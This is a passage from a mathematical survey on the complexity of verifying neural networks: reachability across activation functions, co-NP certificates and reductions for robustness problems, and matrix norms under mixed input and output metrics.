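If t is at most 1/2, the left side is 0, so t = 0. If t is larger, the equation becomes 2t − 1 = t, so t = 1. The constraint therefore lets t represent a truth value. The equation has the same two solutions for the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, and for the clamp min(1, max(0, x)). For leaky ReLU with slope a on the left, where 0 < a < 1, the line through (−1, −a) and (1, 1) gives the equation f(2t − 1) = (1 + a)t − a, whose only solutions are again t = 0 and t = 1.

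Bodirsky and colleagues then reduce from an NP-complete variant of 3-SAT in which no variable is negated and each clause must contain exactly one true variable. With truth values of exactly 0 and 1, the clause with variables p, q and r becomes the equation p + q + r = 1. For ReLU, the whole formula fits into a network with two hidden nodes per variable, ReLU(2t − 1) and ReLU(t). The clauses go into the input specification, whereas Sälzer and Lange's network computes them with its nodes. This makes the network smaller, but the specification needs equations in several variables.

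For some functions, the graph crosses the segment in many places, and t can take more than two values. Bodirsky and colleagues then zoom in on one of the widest gaps and rescale it. Every permitted t lies between 0 and 1/7, which counts as false, or between 6/7 and 1, which counts as true, and each range contains at least one permitted value. A clause becomes

6/7 ≤ p + q + r ≤ 11/7.

The sum is at most 3/7 if no variable is true, between 6/7 and 9/7 if exactly one is true, and at least 12/7 if two or more are true.

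The endpoints must be rational because the linear constraints have rational coefficients. Bodirsky and colleagues construct a relation that has a gap only between irrational points, and its constraint problem is in P. The need for rational endpoints is an obstacle for the exponential function, whose graph has only one rational point, (0, 1).

### Curved functions are at least NP-hard

Wurm avoids the obstacle by letting the network compute the irrational numbers itself. Suppose that f is continuous on some interval and not affine there. Then the interval contains two rational numbers for which the value of f at the midpoint differs from the average of its values at the two ends. After rescaling, these numbers are 0 and 1. Now define

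g(x) = f(x) + f(1 − x) − f(0) − f(1).

This function is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 but not at x = 1/2, and by continuity it is not 0 near 1/2 either. Its graph therefore has a gap between the rational points (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the earlier proof applies.

For f(x) = e^x, g(1/2) = 2√e − 1 − e, or about −0.42, and g is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. For the sigmoid σ with x between 0 and 1, the condition is σ(x) + σ(1 − x) = σ(0) + σ(1). It fails at x = 1/2, where the left side is about 1.245 and the right side is about 1.231. The irrational number σ(1) doesn't have to be written down, because a node with weight 0 and bias 1 produces it.

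Reachability is thus NP-hard for practically every non-linear activation in use, including tanh, GELU and Swish, which is x/(1 + e^(−x)). NP-hardness is only a lower bound, and Wurm asked whether the problem is still in NP for any activation that is not piecewise linear. It is for rounding down, even though that function has infinitely many steps. The equation y = ⌊x⌋ means that y is a whole number with y ≤ x < y + 1, so reachability becomes a mixed-integer linear program.

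### Polynomials: squaring gives multiplication

Nodes that compute z² can multiply two unknowns, since

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

Three squaring nodes and one linear equation therefore express xy = z. Deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution is ∃ℝ-complete, and introducing an unknown for each intermediate result breaks any such system into sums and products.

The equation x³ = 2, for instance, becomes a network with inputs x and u. Its hidden nodes compute x², u², (x + u)² and u. The output specification requires x² = u and (x + u)² − x² − u² = 4. The second condition simplifies to xu = 2, and substituting u = x² gives x³ = 2. The only solution is x ≈ 1.260 and u ≈ 1.587.

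Squaring can be computed from other polynomials by taking differences. For example, (x + 1)³ − x³ = 3x² + 3x + 1, from which linear operations recover x². Each difference lowers the degree by one, so a polynomial of any fixed degree yields a square after a fixed number of steps. Reachability is also in ∃ℝ when the coefficients are rational, because each node contributes one polynomial equation.

Even checking a single given input may be hard for squaring networks, because with fixed inputs they can carry out any straight-line program. Such a program starts from the number 1 and repeatedly adds, subtracts or multiplies earlier results. According to Schaefer and colleagues, deciding whether the program's final number is positive is not known to be in NP.

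Curves that are not polynomials can also encode multiplication. *On Classifying Continuous Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Miltzow and Schmiermann, 2021) proves that addition together with almost any one curved equation is enough for ∃ℝ-completeness. Among other conditions, the curve must bend at some point where its first and second derivatives are rational. The S-shaped activation x/√(1 + x²) meets the conditions at (3/4, 3/5), so its reachability problem is ∃ℝ-complete, whereas Wurm's general argument shows only NP-hardness for this function.

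### Exponential, arctangent and sigmoid

Exponential nodes can multiply positive numbers directly, because if x = e^a and y = e^b, then xy = e^(a+b). Wurm uses this to derive ∃ℝ-hardness for e^x and for ELU, which is linear for positive inputs and exponential for negative ones. Wurm also lists the Gaussian e^(−x²) and the arctangent as ∃ℝ-hard cases.

With some activation functions, inversion is easier to express than multiplication. One ∃ℝ-complete problem, which Wurm uses in 2026 for networks with uncertain weights, has unknowns between 1/2 and 2 and only constraints of the form x + y = z and xy = 1. Arctangent nodes can express the second constraint as arctan x + arctan y = 2 arctan 1, which holds for positive x and y exactly when xy = 1.

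In 2023 Wurm classified the sigmoid only as NP-hard and asked whether it was related to ∃ℝ. It too can express inversion, because σ(z)/(1 − σ(z)) = e^z. Add an input t and require σ(t) = 9/10, so that e^t = 9. Then, for each constraint xy = 1, add an input s and require

σ(s) = (3x − 1)/8 and σ(s + t) = (9 − 3y)/8.

Since e^(s+t) = 9e^s, these conditions imply

(9 − 3y)/(3y − 1) = 9(3x − 1)/(9 − 3x).

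Multiplying out cancels all the linear terms and leaves xy = 1. Conversely, if xy = 1, a suitable s exists. For example, if x = 2, then σ(s) = 5/8 and e^s = 5/3. Then e^(s+t) = 15 and σ(s + t) = 15/16, which gives y = 1/2. Reachability for networks of sigmoid and identity nodes is therefore ∃ℝ-hard. The same holds for tanh, because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1.

### Tarski's problem

Membership in ∃ℝ is harder to establish for the sigmoid, because polynomial equations do not describe it. Its value at every rational number except 0 is irrational, so a computer can only approximate it. Increasingly accurate approximations eventually determine whether an output is above or below a threshold, but they can never determine that the two are exactly equal.

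Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparisons. Tarski's exponential function problem, open since the 1950s, is whether an algorithm can still do this when the statements may also contain e^x. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that one can if Schanuel's conjecture, a major open problem in number theory, is true.

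Isac and colleagues proved in 2023 that verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU nodes is decidable exactly if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. NLReLU is the function ln(1 + max(0, x)). One direction is short: replace each constraint y = σ(x) by (e^x + 1)y = e^x and use the algorithm for real arithmetic with exponentiation. For the other direction, they construct the logarithm from the activations. For x between 0 and 1,

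ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the network can then express multiplication and exponentiation.

Isac and colleagues wanted to remove NLReLU, which few networks use, but Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still states the theorem for all four functions. With the inversion gadget, sigmoid and identity nodes suffice for the equivalence, so NLReLU is unnecessary. With other constants, the gadget inverts numbers in any bounded range of positive values. Because 1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x), repeated inversion gives squares, and squares give products of bounded numbers. Isac and colleagues' proof needs e^s only for s between 0 and 1, where it is the number y satisfying y(1 − σ(s)) = σ(s). Unbounded numbers can be expressed as quotients of bounded ones.

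*Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) shows the same connection for training, where the weights are unknown. The training problem is to decide whether some choice of weights brings a network's error below a given threshold. With sigmoid activations, this problem is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. With sine activations, it is undecidable.

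Isac and colleagues cite a result by Ivanov and colleagues that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. If all hidden nodes are sigmoids, each input xi matters only through exponentials. Replacing these with powers of a new unknown leaves polynomial inequalities with constants such as e, which an algorithm can decide. This does not contradict the one-layer construction for general constraints, because that layer also contains identity nodes, which pass on the inputs themselves.

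Undecidability would also affect safe and unsafe networks differently. Suppose strict inequalities define the unsafe outputs. If a sigmoid network has an unsafe input, it also has a rational one, because a small enough change to the input leaves the output unsafe. A program that tries all rational inputs with increasing precision will eventually find an unsafe input. If the network is safe, the program runs forever.

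Allowing a small error removes the difficulty with exact equality. *Iterated Narrow Networks* defines a version of the problem with a tolerance δ. The answer must be yes if some allowed input gives an output within δ of the target set, and no if every allowed input gives an output more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. It proves that this version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU, Swish and ELU. A rounded input can serve as the certificate because these functions do not magnify small errors too much and an algorithm can compute them to the required precision.

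### Classification by activation

The table gives the complexity of exact reachability with rational weights, linear specifications and identity nodes available.

| Activation | Complexity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and other affine functions with rational coefficients | P | The network is a single linear program |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, steps, clamps and other non-affine piecewise-linear functions | NP-complete | The activation pattern is a certificate, and a gap in the graph creates truth values |
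| Rounding down | NP-complete | It leads to a mixed-integer linear program |
| Non-linear polynomials with rational coefficients | ∃ℝ-complete | Differences give squares, and squares give products |
| x/√(1 + x²) | ∃ℝ-complete | Its curve is algebraic and bends at a suitable rational point |
| Arctangent, Gaussian, ELU | ∃ℝ-hard | They can express multiplication or inversion |
| e^x, sigmoid, tanh | ∃ℝ-hard; decidable exactly if Tarski's problem has a positive answer | They can express both multiplication and exponentiation |
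| GELU, Swish and other functions that are continuous and not affine on some interval | At least NP-hard | The midpoint construction creates a gap |

The main classes have not changed since 2023. In September 2026, Wurm still relied on the same classification by activation function. In November, *Iterated Narrow Networks* still described contested hypotheses as determining whether exact verification is decidable for smooth activations. The 2026 result that uncertain weights make verification ∃ℝ-complete even for identity networks concerns a different problem, since the table assumes known weights.

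## 2024: robustness under the sum and maximum metrics

The classification by activation function concerns reachability. The robustness problems also involve a distance on inputs and outputs. In 2024, Wurm proved that for piecewise-linear activations these problems are in co-NP under both the sum and the maximum metric, like interval verification and equivalence. For ReLU networks under the maximum metric, all five problems are co-NP-complete, and so exactly as hard as the negation of reachability.

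### Certificates for "no" answers

Wurm's certificate for a "no" answer to interval verification consists of the index of a violated output inequality and the network's activation pattern on an input that violates it. The linear program for reachability checks this certificate once the opposite of the violated inequality replaces the output specification.

Wurm writes out only this case and remarks that the others work the same way. They do, but each needs different information besides the activation pattern. In the table below, ti stands for Ni(x) − Ni(x̄), the change in output i from the reference input x̄ to x. The algorithm computes the constants Ni(x̄) by running the network once on x̄.

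| Problem | Added to the pattern | Violated condition |
|---|---|---|
| Interval verification | an output inequality a·N(x) ≤ b | a·N(x) > b |
| Equivalence of N and N′ | the pattern of N′, an output i, and which network's output is larger | Ni(x) > N′i(x), or the reverse |
| Classification robustness for class j | another class i | Ni(x) > Nj(x), or ≥ if i < j |
| Standard robustness, maximum metric | an output i and a sign s | s·ti > δ |
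| Standard robustness, sum metric | a sign for every output | s1·t1 + … + sm·tm > δ |
| Lipschitz robustness, maximum metric | an output i and a sign s | s·ti > L·r |
| Lipschitz robustness, sum metric | a sign for every output | s1·t1 + … + sm·tm > L·(z1 + … + zn) |

For the three robustness problems, the program also contains inequalities that keep x within distance ε of x̄. These use auxiliary variables zk for the sum metric, each at least |xk − x̄k|, and a single variable r for the maximum metric, which is at least as large as every |xk − x̄k|.

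For the sum metric, a choice of signs can show that the output lies outside the diamond of radius δ, just as it can for a point outside the input ball. The true distance |t1| + … + |tm| is the largest of the 2^m sums s1·t1 + … + sm·tm, because si·ti is at most |ti| and equals it when si matches the sign of ti. For t = (2, −3, 1), the signs (+, −, +) give 6, the true distance, while (+, +, +) gives 0. A badly chosen sign vector can underestimate the distance but never overestimate it, so it cannot make an output inside the diamond appear to be outside. The sign vector adds only m bits to the certificate.

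The input distance needs no signs. A violation of Lipschitz robustness requires this distance to be small, so choosing a zk larger than the true difference only makes the condition for a violation harder to satisfy. An image classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes therefore needs ten signs instead of 794.

All these cases also follow from Bollig's result on formulas that may contain several ReLU networks and the connective "or". As a corollary, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* states that deciding whether such a formula is false is co-NP-complete. Such a formula can express the sum metric with a variable wi for each output and the condition "wi = ti or wi = −ti". The certificate's choice between the two sides for each output gives the sign vector. In 2026, Wurm traced such membership proofs further back, to a theorem Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 about addition and comparison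 of real numbers.

### The example network

The small network from the beginning puts the reference point (0, 0) in class 1. To find how far an input can move before its class changes, we can make the radius r a variable and minimise it, with one linear program per activation pattern. In the upper wedge, h1 is active and h2 is inactive, and the program for the maximum metric is:

minimise r subject to

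x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0,

2x1 + 2x2 ≥ 3,

−r ≤ x1 ≤ r and −r ≤ x2 ≤ r.

The middle condition is s2 ≥ s1. Since x1 and x2 are at most r, it implies 3 ≤ 4r, so r is at least 3/4. The point (3/4, 3/4) achieves this bound. For the sum metric, the last line becomes ±x1 ≤ z1, ±x2 ≤ z2 and z1 + z2 ≤ r. The middle condition then implies 3 ≤ 2r, so r is at least 3/2, and the same point achieves this bound.

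In the right-hand wedge, both hidden nodes are active and s2 ≥ s1 becomes x1 + 3x2 ≥ 3. Under the maximum metric, this again implies 3 ≤ 4r. Under the sum metric, we also need the wedge's inequality, x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Adding it to x1 + 3x2 ≥ 3 gives 2x1 + 2x2 ≥ 3, so r is at least 3/2. Without the wedge's inequality, the program would accept the point (0, 1), at distance 1. But that point lies in the upper wedge, and the network still assigns it class 1, with scores of 3 and 2.

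| Wedge | h1, h2 | Condition for s2 ≥ s1 | Smallest sum distance | Smallest maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | active, inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| Right-hand | active, active | x1 + 3x2 ≥ 3 | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| Left-hand | inactive, inactive | 0 ≥ 3 | no solution | no solution |
| Lower | inactive, active | 0 ≥ 3 + x1 − x2 | no solution | no solution |

The class therefore first changes at distance 1.5 from (0, 0) in the sum metric and 0.75 in the maximum metric. In both metrics, it changes at (0.75, 0.75), the kink in the border between the classes. In the sum metric, the rest of the border from (0, 1.5) to (0.75, 0.75) is also at distance 1.5.

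The scores tie at the border, and the tie goes to class 1, so the network is still robust for ε = 0.75 in the maximum metric, but not for any larger ε. At (0.76, 0.76), for example, the scores are 3 and 3.04. This extra check is necessary because the programs use ≥, and two scores can touch without crossing. For ε = 0.76, class 2 and the pattern "h1 active, h2 inactive" form a certificate that the network is not robust.

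Standard robustness also depends on the metric. The scores at (0, 0) are 3 and 0, so the changes are t1 = h2 and t2 = 2·h1. Neither can be negative, so only (+, +) of the four sign vectors matters. Within the diamond |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1, the sum h2 + 2·h1 is at most 2 in the upper wedge, 3 in the right-hand wedge, 1 in the lower wedge and 0 in the left-hand wedge. The smallest δ for ε = 1 is therefore 3, reached at (1, 0), compared with 4 under the maximum metric. The hidden nodes have no biases, so doubling x doubles both changes, and Lipschitz robustness under the sum metric holds with L = 3 for every ε.

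### Identity networks and a gap in the proof

An identity network has only one activation pattern, so each possible violation can be checked with one linear program. With m outputs, equivalence takes 2m programs, classification robustness takes m − 1, and standard or Lipschitz robustness under the maximum metric takes 2m. Interval verification takes one program per output inequality. Wurm's proof that all these problems are in P relies on the claim that the number of programs is always linear.

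That claim is false for standard and Lipschitz robustness under the sum metric. Each sign vector leads to its own linear program, so a classifier with m classes would need 2^m programs, or 2^1000 for 1,000 classes.

The problems are nevertheless in P, because a ball in the sum metric has only 2n corners, the points reached from x̄ by moving a single coordinate up or down by ε. Every other point of the ball is a weighted average of corners. An identity network computes an affine map x ↦ Ax + b, so its output change at such a point is the same weighted average of the changes at the corners. By the triangle inequality, the size of this average is at most that of the largest change at a corner.

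It is therefore enough to check the corners. Moving coordinate k by ε changes the output by ε times the k-th column of A, and moving it the other way gives a change of the same size. Standard robustness holds exactly when

ε · (largest column sum of absolute values in A) ≤ δ.

For ε > 0, Lipschitz robustness holds exactly when the largest column sum is at most L. An algorithm can find the columns by running the network on n + 1 inputs (0 and the n unit vectors), without solving any linear programs.

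For example, the identity network with outputs 2x1 + x2 and 3x1 has a matrix A with columns (2, 3) and (1, 0), which sum to 5 and 1. Under the sum metric, an input change of total size ε therefore changes the output by at most 5ε, and changing only x1 reaches this bound. Under the maximum metric, the largest row sum of absolute values determines the bound. Both rows, (2, 1) and (3, 0), sum to 3, so an input change of size ε changes the output by at most 3ε.

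This shortcut does not extend to ReLU networks, even for a single activation pattern. The pattern's inequalities cut off parts of the diamond, and what remains can have exponentially many corners. The shortcut also fails with the maximum metric on inputs and the sum metric on outputs, because a box has 2^n corners.

### A 3-SAT network without a truth-value test

Wurm proves that the problems are co-NP-hard for ReLU networks by starting from global standard robustness, a variant with no fixed reference input. It requires that every two inputs x and y with d(x, y) ≤ ε satisfy d(N(x), N(y)) ≤ δ. The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a network that meets this requirement exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

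The network has one input per variable. It first clamps the input to a value c between 0 and 1, using c = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). It then computes two literal values:

2·ReLU(c − 1/2) for the variable and 2·ReLU(1/2 − c) for its negation.

An input of 1 gives the values 1 and 0, and an input of 0 gives 0 and 1. For any other input, at least one of the two values is 0, and at 1/2 both are. The network adds each clause's three literal values and clamps the result to the interval from 0 to 1. The output M is the sum of these clamped results over all m clauses.

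For the formula (p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r), the network computes the following values:

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | First clause | Second clause | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks in the NP-hardness proof for reachability needed extra gadgets to test whether each input was a truth value. Those gadgets are unnecessary here because inputs between 0 and 1 can never increase M above what a truth assignment achieves. Rounding every input above 1/2 to "true" and every other input to "false" gives a truth assignment. If a clause is false under this assignment, each of its literals has the value 0, so the clause contributes 0. Every other clause contributes at most 1. M is therefore at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies.

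Now let ε = 1/2 and δ = m − 1/2, and use the maximum metric. If the formula is satisfiable, the network outputs m at a satisfying assignment and 0 at (1/2, …, 1/2). These inputs are 1/2 apart, so the network is not robust. If the formula is unsatisfiable, M lies between 0 and m − 1 everywhere, so no two outputs differ by more than m − 1 and the network is robust.

Wurm sets ε = ∞ instead of 1/2, which works for this reduction, but the next one multiplies by ε and needs a finite number. In 2026, Wurm published a smaller version of the network, with two hidden layers and 4n + 2m + 1 nodes besides the inputs, and stated the rounding argument as a separate lemma. The 2024 version adds up the clauses only in its seventh layer.

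### The chain of reductions

Wurm carries the hardness from global standard robustness to the other problems by a chain of four reductions:

global standard robustness → equivalence → classification robustness → standard robustness → interval verification.

Each arrow represents a construction that turns an instance of the left problem into an instance of the right problem with the same answer, so if the left problem is hard, the right one is too.

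**Global standard robustness to equivalence.** Given a network N with n inputs, the construction builds a network with 2n inputs, x and y. It clamps each yk to the interval from −ε to ε:

f(yk) = ReLU(yk + ε) − ReLU(yk − ε) − ε.

It then runs one copy of N on x and another on x + f(y). As y varies, x + f(y) takes every value in the box of radius ε around x. For each output i, the network computes

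ReLU(Ni(x) − Ni(x + f(y)) − δ)

and the same expression with the two copies swapped. All of these values are 0 for all x and y exactly when N is globally robust. Equivalence with a network that always outputs 0 therefore gives the answer. Wurm's own formula for the shift is ε·(ReLU(yk) − ReLU(yk − 1) − 1/2), which reaches only ±ε/2 and so tests robustness for half the intended radius. Replacing the factor ε by 2ε corrects it.

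Network equivalence reduces to classification robustness. The reduction combines two networks N and N′, each with m outputs, into one network with 2m + 1 outputs: the constant 0, the differences Ni(x) − N′i(x), and their negatives. If N and N′ compute the same function, all outputs are 0 at every input. If they differ at some input, at least one output is positive there. So N and N′ are equivalent exactly when the constant's class has the maximum output at every input, which is classification robustness with an infinite radius.

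Wurm's 2024 definitions allow ε = ∞, but a finite radius would also work. If two ReLU networks differ, they differ at an input with polynomially many digits, so a large enough radius can be written in polynomial length. Wurm puts the constant output last, but it has to come first. Equivalent networks produce a tie between all classes at every input. This tie must be resolved in favor of the constant, and ties go to the class with the smallest index.

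**Classification robustness to standard robustness.** Suppose the question is whether class 1 wins throughout a ball around x̄. The construction adds nodes that compute

β(x) = ReLU(N2(x) − N1(x)) + … + ReLU(Nm(x) − N1(x)).

This is 0 exactly where class 1 wins. Standard robustness with δ = 0 means that β is constant on the ball, but the constant could be positive. A second output rules this out:

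γ(x) = ReLU(β(x) − |x1 − x̄1| − … − |xn − x̄n|).

If β is a constant c > 0, then γ equals c at x̄ and is smaller everywhere else. Both outputs are constant only if β is 0 throughout the ball.

For ReLU networks, one could instead run the network at x̄ and check its class. Wurm's construction avoids this step, so it also works for networks that combine ReLU with functions such as the exponential. For those networks, there may be no general algorithm that decides which of two outputs is larger, even at a known input.

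The last construction reduces standard robustness to interval verification by placing two copies of N side by side. The input specification fixes the first copy's input at x̄ and confines the second's to the box of radius ε around x̄. The output specification requires −δ ≤ Ni(x) − Ni(x̄) ≤ δ for every i.

Under the sum metric, this output specification would need 2^m inequalities. To avoid this, ReLU nodes can compute the absolute differences, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The network then adds them up, and the specification requires only that the sum be at most δ. The auxiliary variables for the input ball become additional inputs that don't affect the network's output.

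Deciding whether a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable is co-NP-complete, so every problem in the chain is co-NP-hard for ReLU networks. The certificates show that the last four are in co-NP, and global standard robustness is in co-NP because it reduces to equivalence. All five are therefore co-NP-complete under the maximum metric. Wurm's result also covers Lipschitz robustness, which is hard by a separate reduction from 3-SAT. *Iterated Narrow Networks* later proved that interval verification remains co-NP-complete even when no hidden layer has more than four nodes.

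### A shorter proof, and the sum metric

For ReLU networks, the first arrow is unnecessary. In 2026, Wurm gave a two-line proof that equivalence is co-NP-hard, using the 3-SAT network M and one more node:

g(x) = ReLU(M(x) − (m − 1)).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, M never exceeds m − 1 and g is 0 everywhere. If it is satisfiable, g is 1 at every satisfying assignment. So g is equivalent to the zero network exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

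From this starting point, each remaining problem in the chain amounts to deciding whether a ReLU network with non-negative outputs ever outputs anything other than 0. For classification robustness, the scores are 0, g and −g, and class 1 wins everywhere exactly when g is 0 everywhere. For standard robustness, β is g. For interval verification, the specification requires g(x) to equal its value at the reference point, which is 0 if that point is (1/2, …, 1/2).

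The same example shows that classification and standard robustness are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks under the sum metric too, although Wurm's 2024 corollary lists only the maximum metric. Every truth assignment lies at distance 1/2 from (1/2, …, 1/2) in the maximum metric and at distance n/2 in the sum metric, so the sum ball with ε = n/2 contains all truth assignments. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is 0 outside the cube as well. The paper leaves open whether Lipschitz robustness is complete under the sum metric.

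### Reductions for other activations

Several of the constructions do not depend on piecewise-linear activations, so they can also be used to compare the problems when their exact complexity is unknown. Under the maximum metric, classification robustness and standard robustness both reduce to interval verification for every set of activation functions. For example, an algorithm for interval verification of sigmoid networks would also solve both robustness problems for those networks.

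Standard robustness under the maximum metric also reduces to classification robustness if identity nodes are available. The scores in the construction are the constant δ and all the differences Ni(x) − Ni(x̄) and Ni(x̄) − Ni(x). The constant is the highest score throughout the ball exactly when no output differs from its value at x̄ by more than δ. Together with the reduction in the opposite direction, this makes the two problems equally hard for any set of activations that includes ReLU and the identity.

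Wurm also considers a version of classification robustness that does not specify the class and only requires all inputs in the ball to have the same one. An algorithm can solve it by trying every class j in turn. For ReLU networks, running the network at x̄ shows which class to try. The reverse reduction is less obvious. It first combines all violations for class j into a single value g(x) between 0 and 1, which is 0 exactly where no score exceeds that of j. It then builds a network with the scores

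0, g(x) − K·ReLU(x1 − x̄1), g(x) − K·ReLU(x̄1 − x1),

where K is large enough to make each of the last two scores negative somewhere in the ball. Neither of those classes can win everywhere. If g is positive at some input, at least one of the two scores is positive there, because at most one of the subtracted terms is non-zero. The network then has more than one class in the ball. If g is 0 throughout the ball, the first class always wins.

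A global version of classification robustness would be of little use. For a continuous network that assigns at least two classes, some inputs of different classes are arbitrarily close together, so no positive radius works for every input. Wurm gives an example that is globally robust, but only because the two classes tie along a wide strip where either counts as correct, and it is no longer robust once a rule breaks the ties. The global version of standard robustness, however, is a reasonable property to require of a trained network, since outputs can change gradually.

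### Extracted rules and the later preprint

The same certificates work for more complicated properties. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies rules of the form "if the input satisfies φ, then the output satisfies ψ". Algorithms extract such rules from trained networks to explain their behaviour, often using heuristics that do not guarantee correct rules. The conditions φ and ψ may combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", so the sets they describe need not be convex. A rule may also apply whenever at least r of t given conditions hold.

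A certificate that a network violates a rule contains the activation pattern and, for every inequality in the rule, whether the input or output satisfies it. An algorithm can then check the logical part of the rule without knowing the input, and use a linear program to test whether an input with these properties exists. Checking rules is therefore in co-NP, and Wurm proves that it is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The result covers monotonicity rules, such as that a credit score must never fall when income rises. These rules compare the outputs for two inputs, so the proof uses two copies of the network, as in the reduction from standard robustness to interval verification.

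A later preprint on the French archive HAL, *Complexity of Reachability and Verification Problems in Neural Networks* (2024), combines the work on reachability and robustness. According to Wurm's 2026 paper, it treats reachability, interval verification, equivalence, network minimisation and the robustness problems in a common notation. The 2026 paper credits the preprint with showing that interval verification and equivalence are co-NP-complete, as in the conference paper, and adapts its 3-SAT network from a theorem in the preprint.

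The preprint's definition of interval verification differs in using strict inequalities for the output specification, so an output exactly on the boundary counts as a violation. The violated condition in the certificate then becomes a·N(x) ≥ b instead of a·N(x) > b, and the problem stays in co-NP. For network minimisation, the preprint's upper bound assumes that the smaller network's weights have only polynomially many digits.

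## What the metric changes: mixed, sum-only and Euclidean distances

The co-NP certificates for robustness need linear inequalities, which only the sum and maximum metrics provide. In 2024, Wurm concluded that using any other p-metric crosses "the presumably large gap in computational complexity between NP and ∃ℝ". Wurm does not prove this, and for classification robustness under Euclidean distance it is false unless NP equals ∃ℝ. Even with linear metrics, the problem can be hard. Standard robustness is co-NP-complete even for identity networks if the maximum metric measures inputs and the sum metric measures outputs.

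### Mixed metrics and matrix norms

Standard robustness normally uses one metric for both inputs and outputs, but a user may want two. For example, every pixel of an image may change a little, while the total change in the scores must stay small. An identity network computes x ↦ Ax + b, so an input change t causes the output change At. The largest output change for input changes of size at most ε is ε·‖A‖, where

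‖A‖ = the largest size of At over all t of size at most 1.

This number is a matrix norm that depends on both metrics. Standard robustness holds exactly when ε·‖A‖ ≤ δ, whatever the reference point is.

The network with outputs x1 + 2x2 and 3x1 − 4x2 has a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, −4). As in the earlier identity network, the norm with the sum metric on both sides (sum-to-sum) is the largest column sum of absolute values, here 2 + 4 = 6. With the maximum metric on both sides, it is the largest row sum of absolute values, here 3 + 4 = 7.

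For maximum-to-sum, the worst input change is a corner of the box. The corner (1, 1) gives the output change (3, −1), of total size 4, and (1, −1) gives (−1, 7), of total size 8. The other two corners give the same output changes with the signs reversed, so the norm is 8.

The sum-to-sum norm can be computed by checking only the 2n corners of the ball. A box has 2^n corners, but under the maximum metric each output can be maximised separately by matching the signs of t to the signs in its row. In the maximum-to-sum case, the same input must be used for all outputs. The first output changes most at (1, 1) and the second at (1, −1), so no input achieves the total of 3 + 7 = 10.

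The table gives the norm of A for every combination of the two linear metrics and Euclidean distance. An asterisk marks the combinations that are NP-hard for general matrices.

| Input metric | Sum on outputs | Euclidean on outputs | Maximum on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | √20 ≈ 4.47 | 4 |
| Euclidean | √40 ≈ 6.32 * | ≈ 5.12 | 5 |
| Maximum | 8 * | √50 ≈ 7.07 * | 7 |

Steinberg (2005), in *Computation of Matrix Norms with Applications to Robust Optimization*, gives formulas for the easy cases. With the sum metric on inputs, the norm is the size of the largest column, measured in the output metric. With the maximum metric on outputs, it is the size of the largest row, measured in the sum metric for maximum-metric inputs, the Euclidean metric for Euclidean inputs, and the maximum metric for sum-metric inputs.

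The Euclidean-to-Euclidean norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which here is 15 + √125. An algorithm can compare the norm with a rational bound L without computing roots. The norm is at most L exactly when L²I − AᵀA has no negative eigenvalue, and Gaussian elimination can test this with rational numbers. For L = 5, L²I − AᵀA has rows (15, 10) and (10, 5) and determinant −25, so the norm exceeds 5. For L = 5.2, the determinant is about 20 and both diagonal entries are positive, so the norm is below 5.2.

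Rohn (1995), in *NP-Hardness Results for Some Linear and Quadratic Problems*, proved that the maximum-to-sum norm is NP-hard to compute. The proof uses maximum cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, give a particularly short reduction. Their matrix is an identity network with one input per vertex and one output, xu − xv, for each edge between vertices u and v. At a corner of the box, every input is 1 or −1, which places its vertex in one of the two groups. An output is 2 or −2 if its edge joins the two groups and 0 otherwise, so the norm is twice the size of the maximum cut.

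For a triangle, the outputs are x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x1 − x3. The input (1, −1, −1) gives 2, 0 and 2. Their sum is 4, twice the number of edges in the triangle's maximum cut. Each output can reach 2 on its own, but all three cannot reach it together, because no division of three vertices into two groups separates all three pairs.

The same network covers the other two hard combinations. With Euclidean distance on the outputs, its norm is 2·√c, where c is the size of the maximum cut. Transposing the matrix gives the Euclidean-to-sum case. In all three cases, a vector of signs is a short certificate that the norm exceeds a given bound. Standard robustness is therefore co-NP-complete for these combinations, even for identity networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. For ReLU networks, standard robustness is already co-NP-complete when inputs and outputs both use the sum metric or both use the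 maximum metric, so mixing the two does not change the complexity.

Good approximations exist for the three hard cases. *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality* (Alon and Naor, 2006) gives a randomised algorithm for the maximum-to-sum norm that finds an input whose output change is, on average, more than 0.56 times the largest possible. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 12/13 unless P = NP. For verification, an upper bound on the norm is more useful than such an input, and Alon and Naor's method also gives an upper bound that is at most 1.79 times the true value. A verifier that accepts only when ε times this bound is at most δ never accepts a non-robust network, though it rejects some robust ones. Steinberg describes a bound that is at most about 1.25 times the true value when one of the two metrics is Euclidean.

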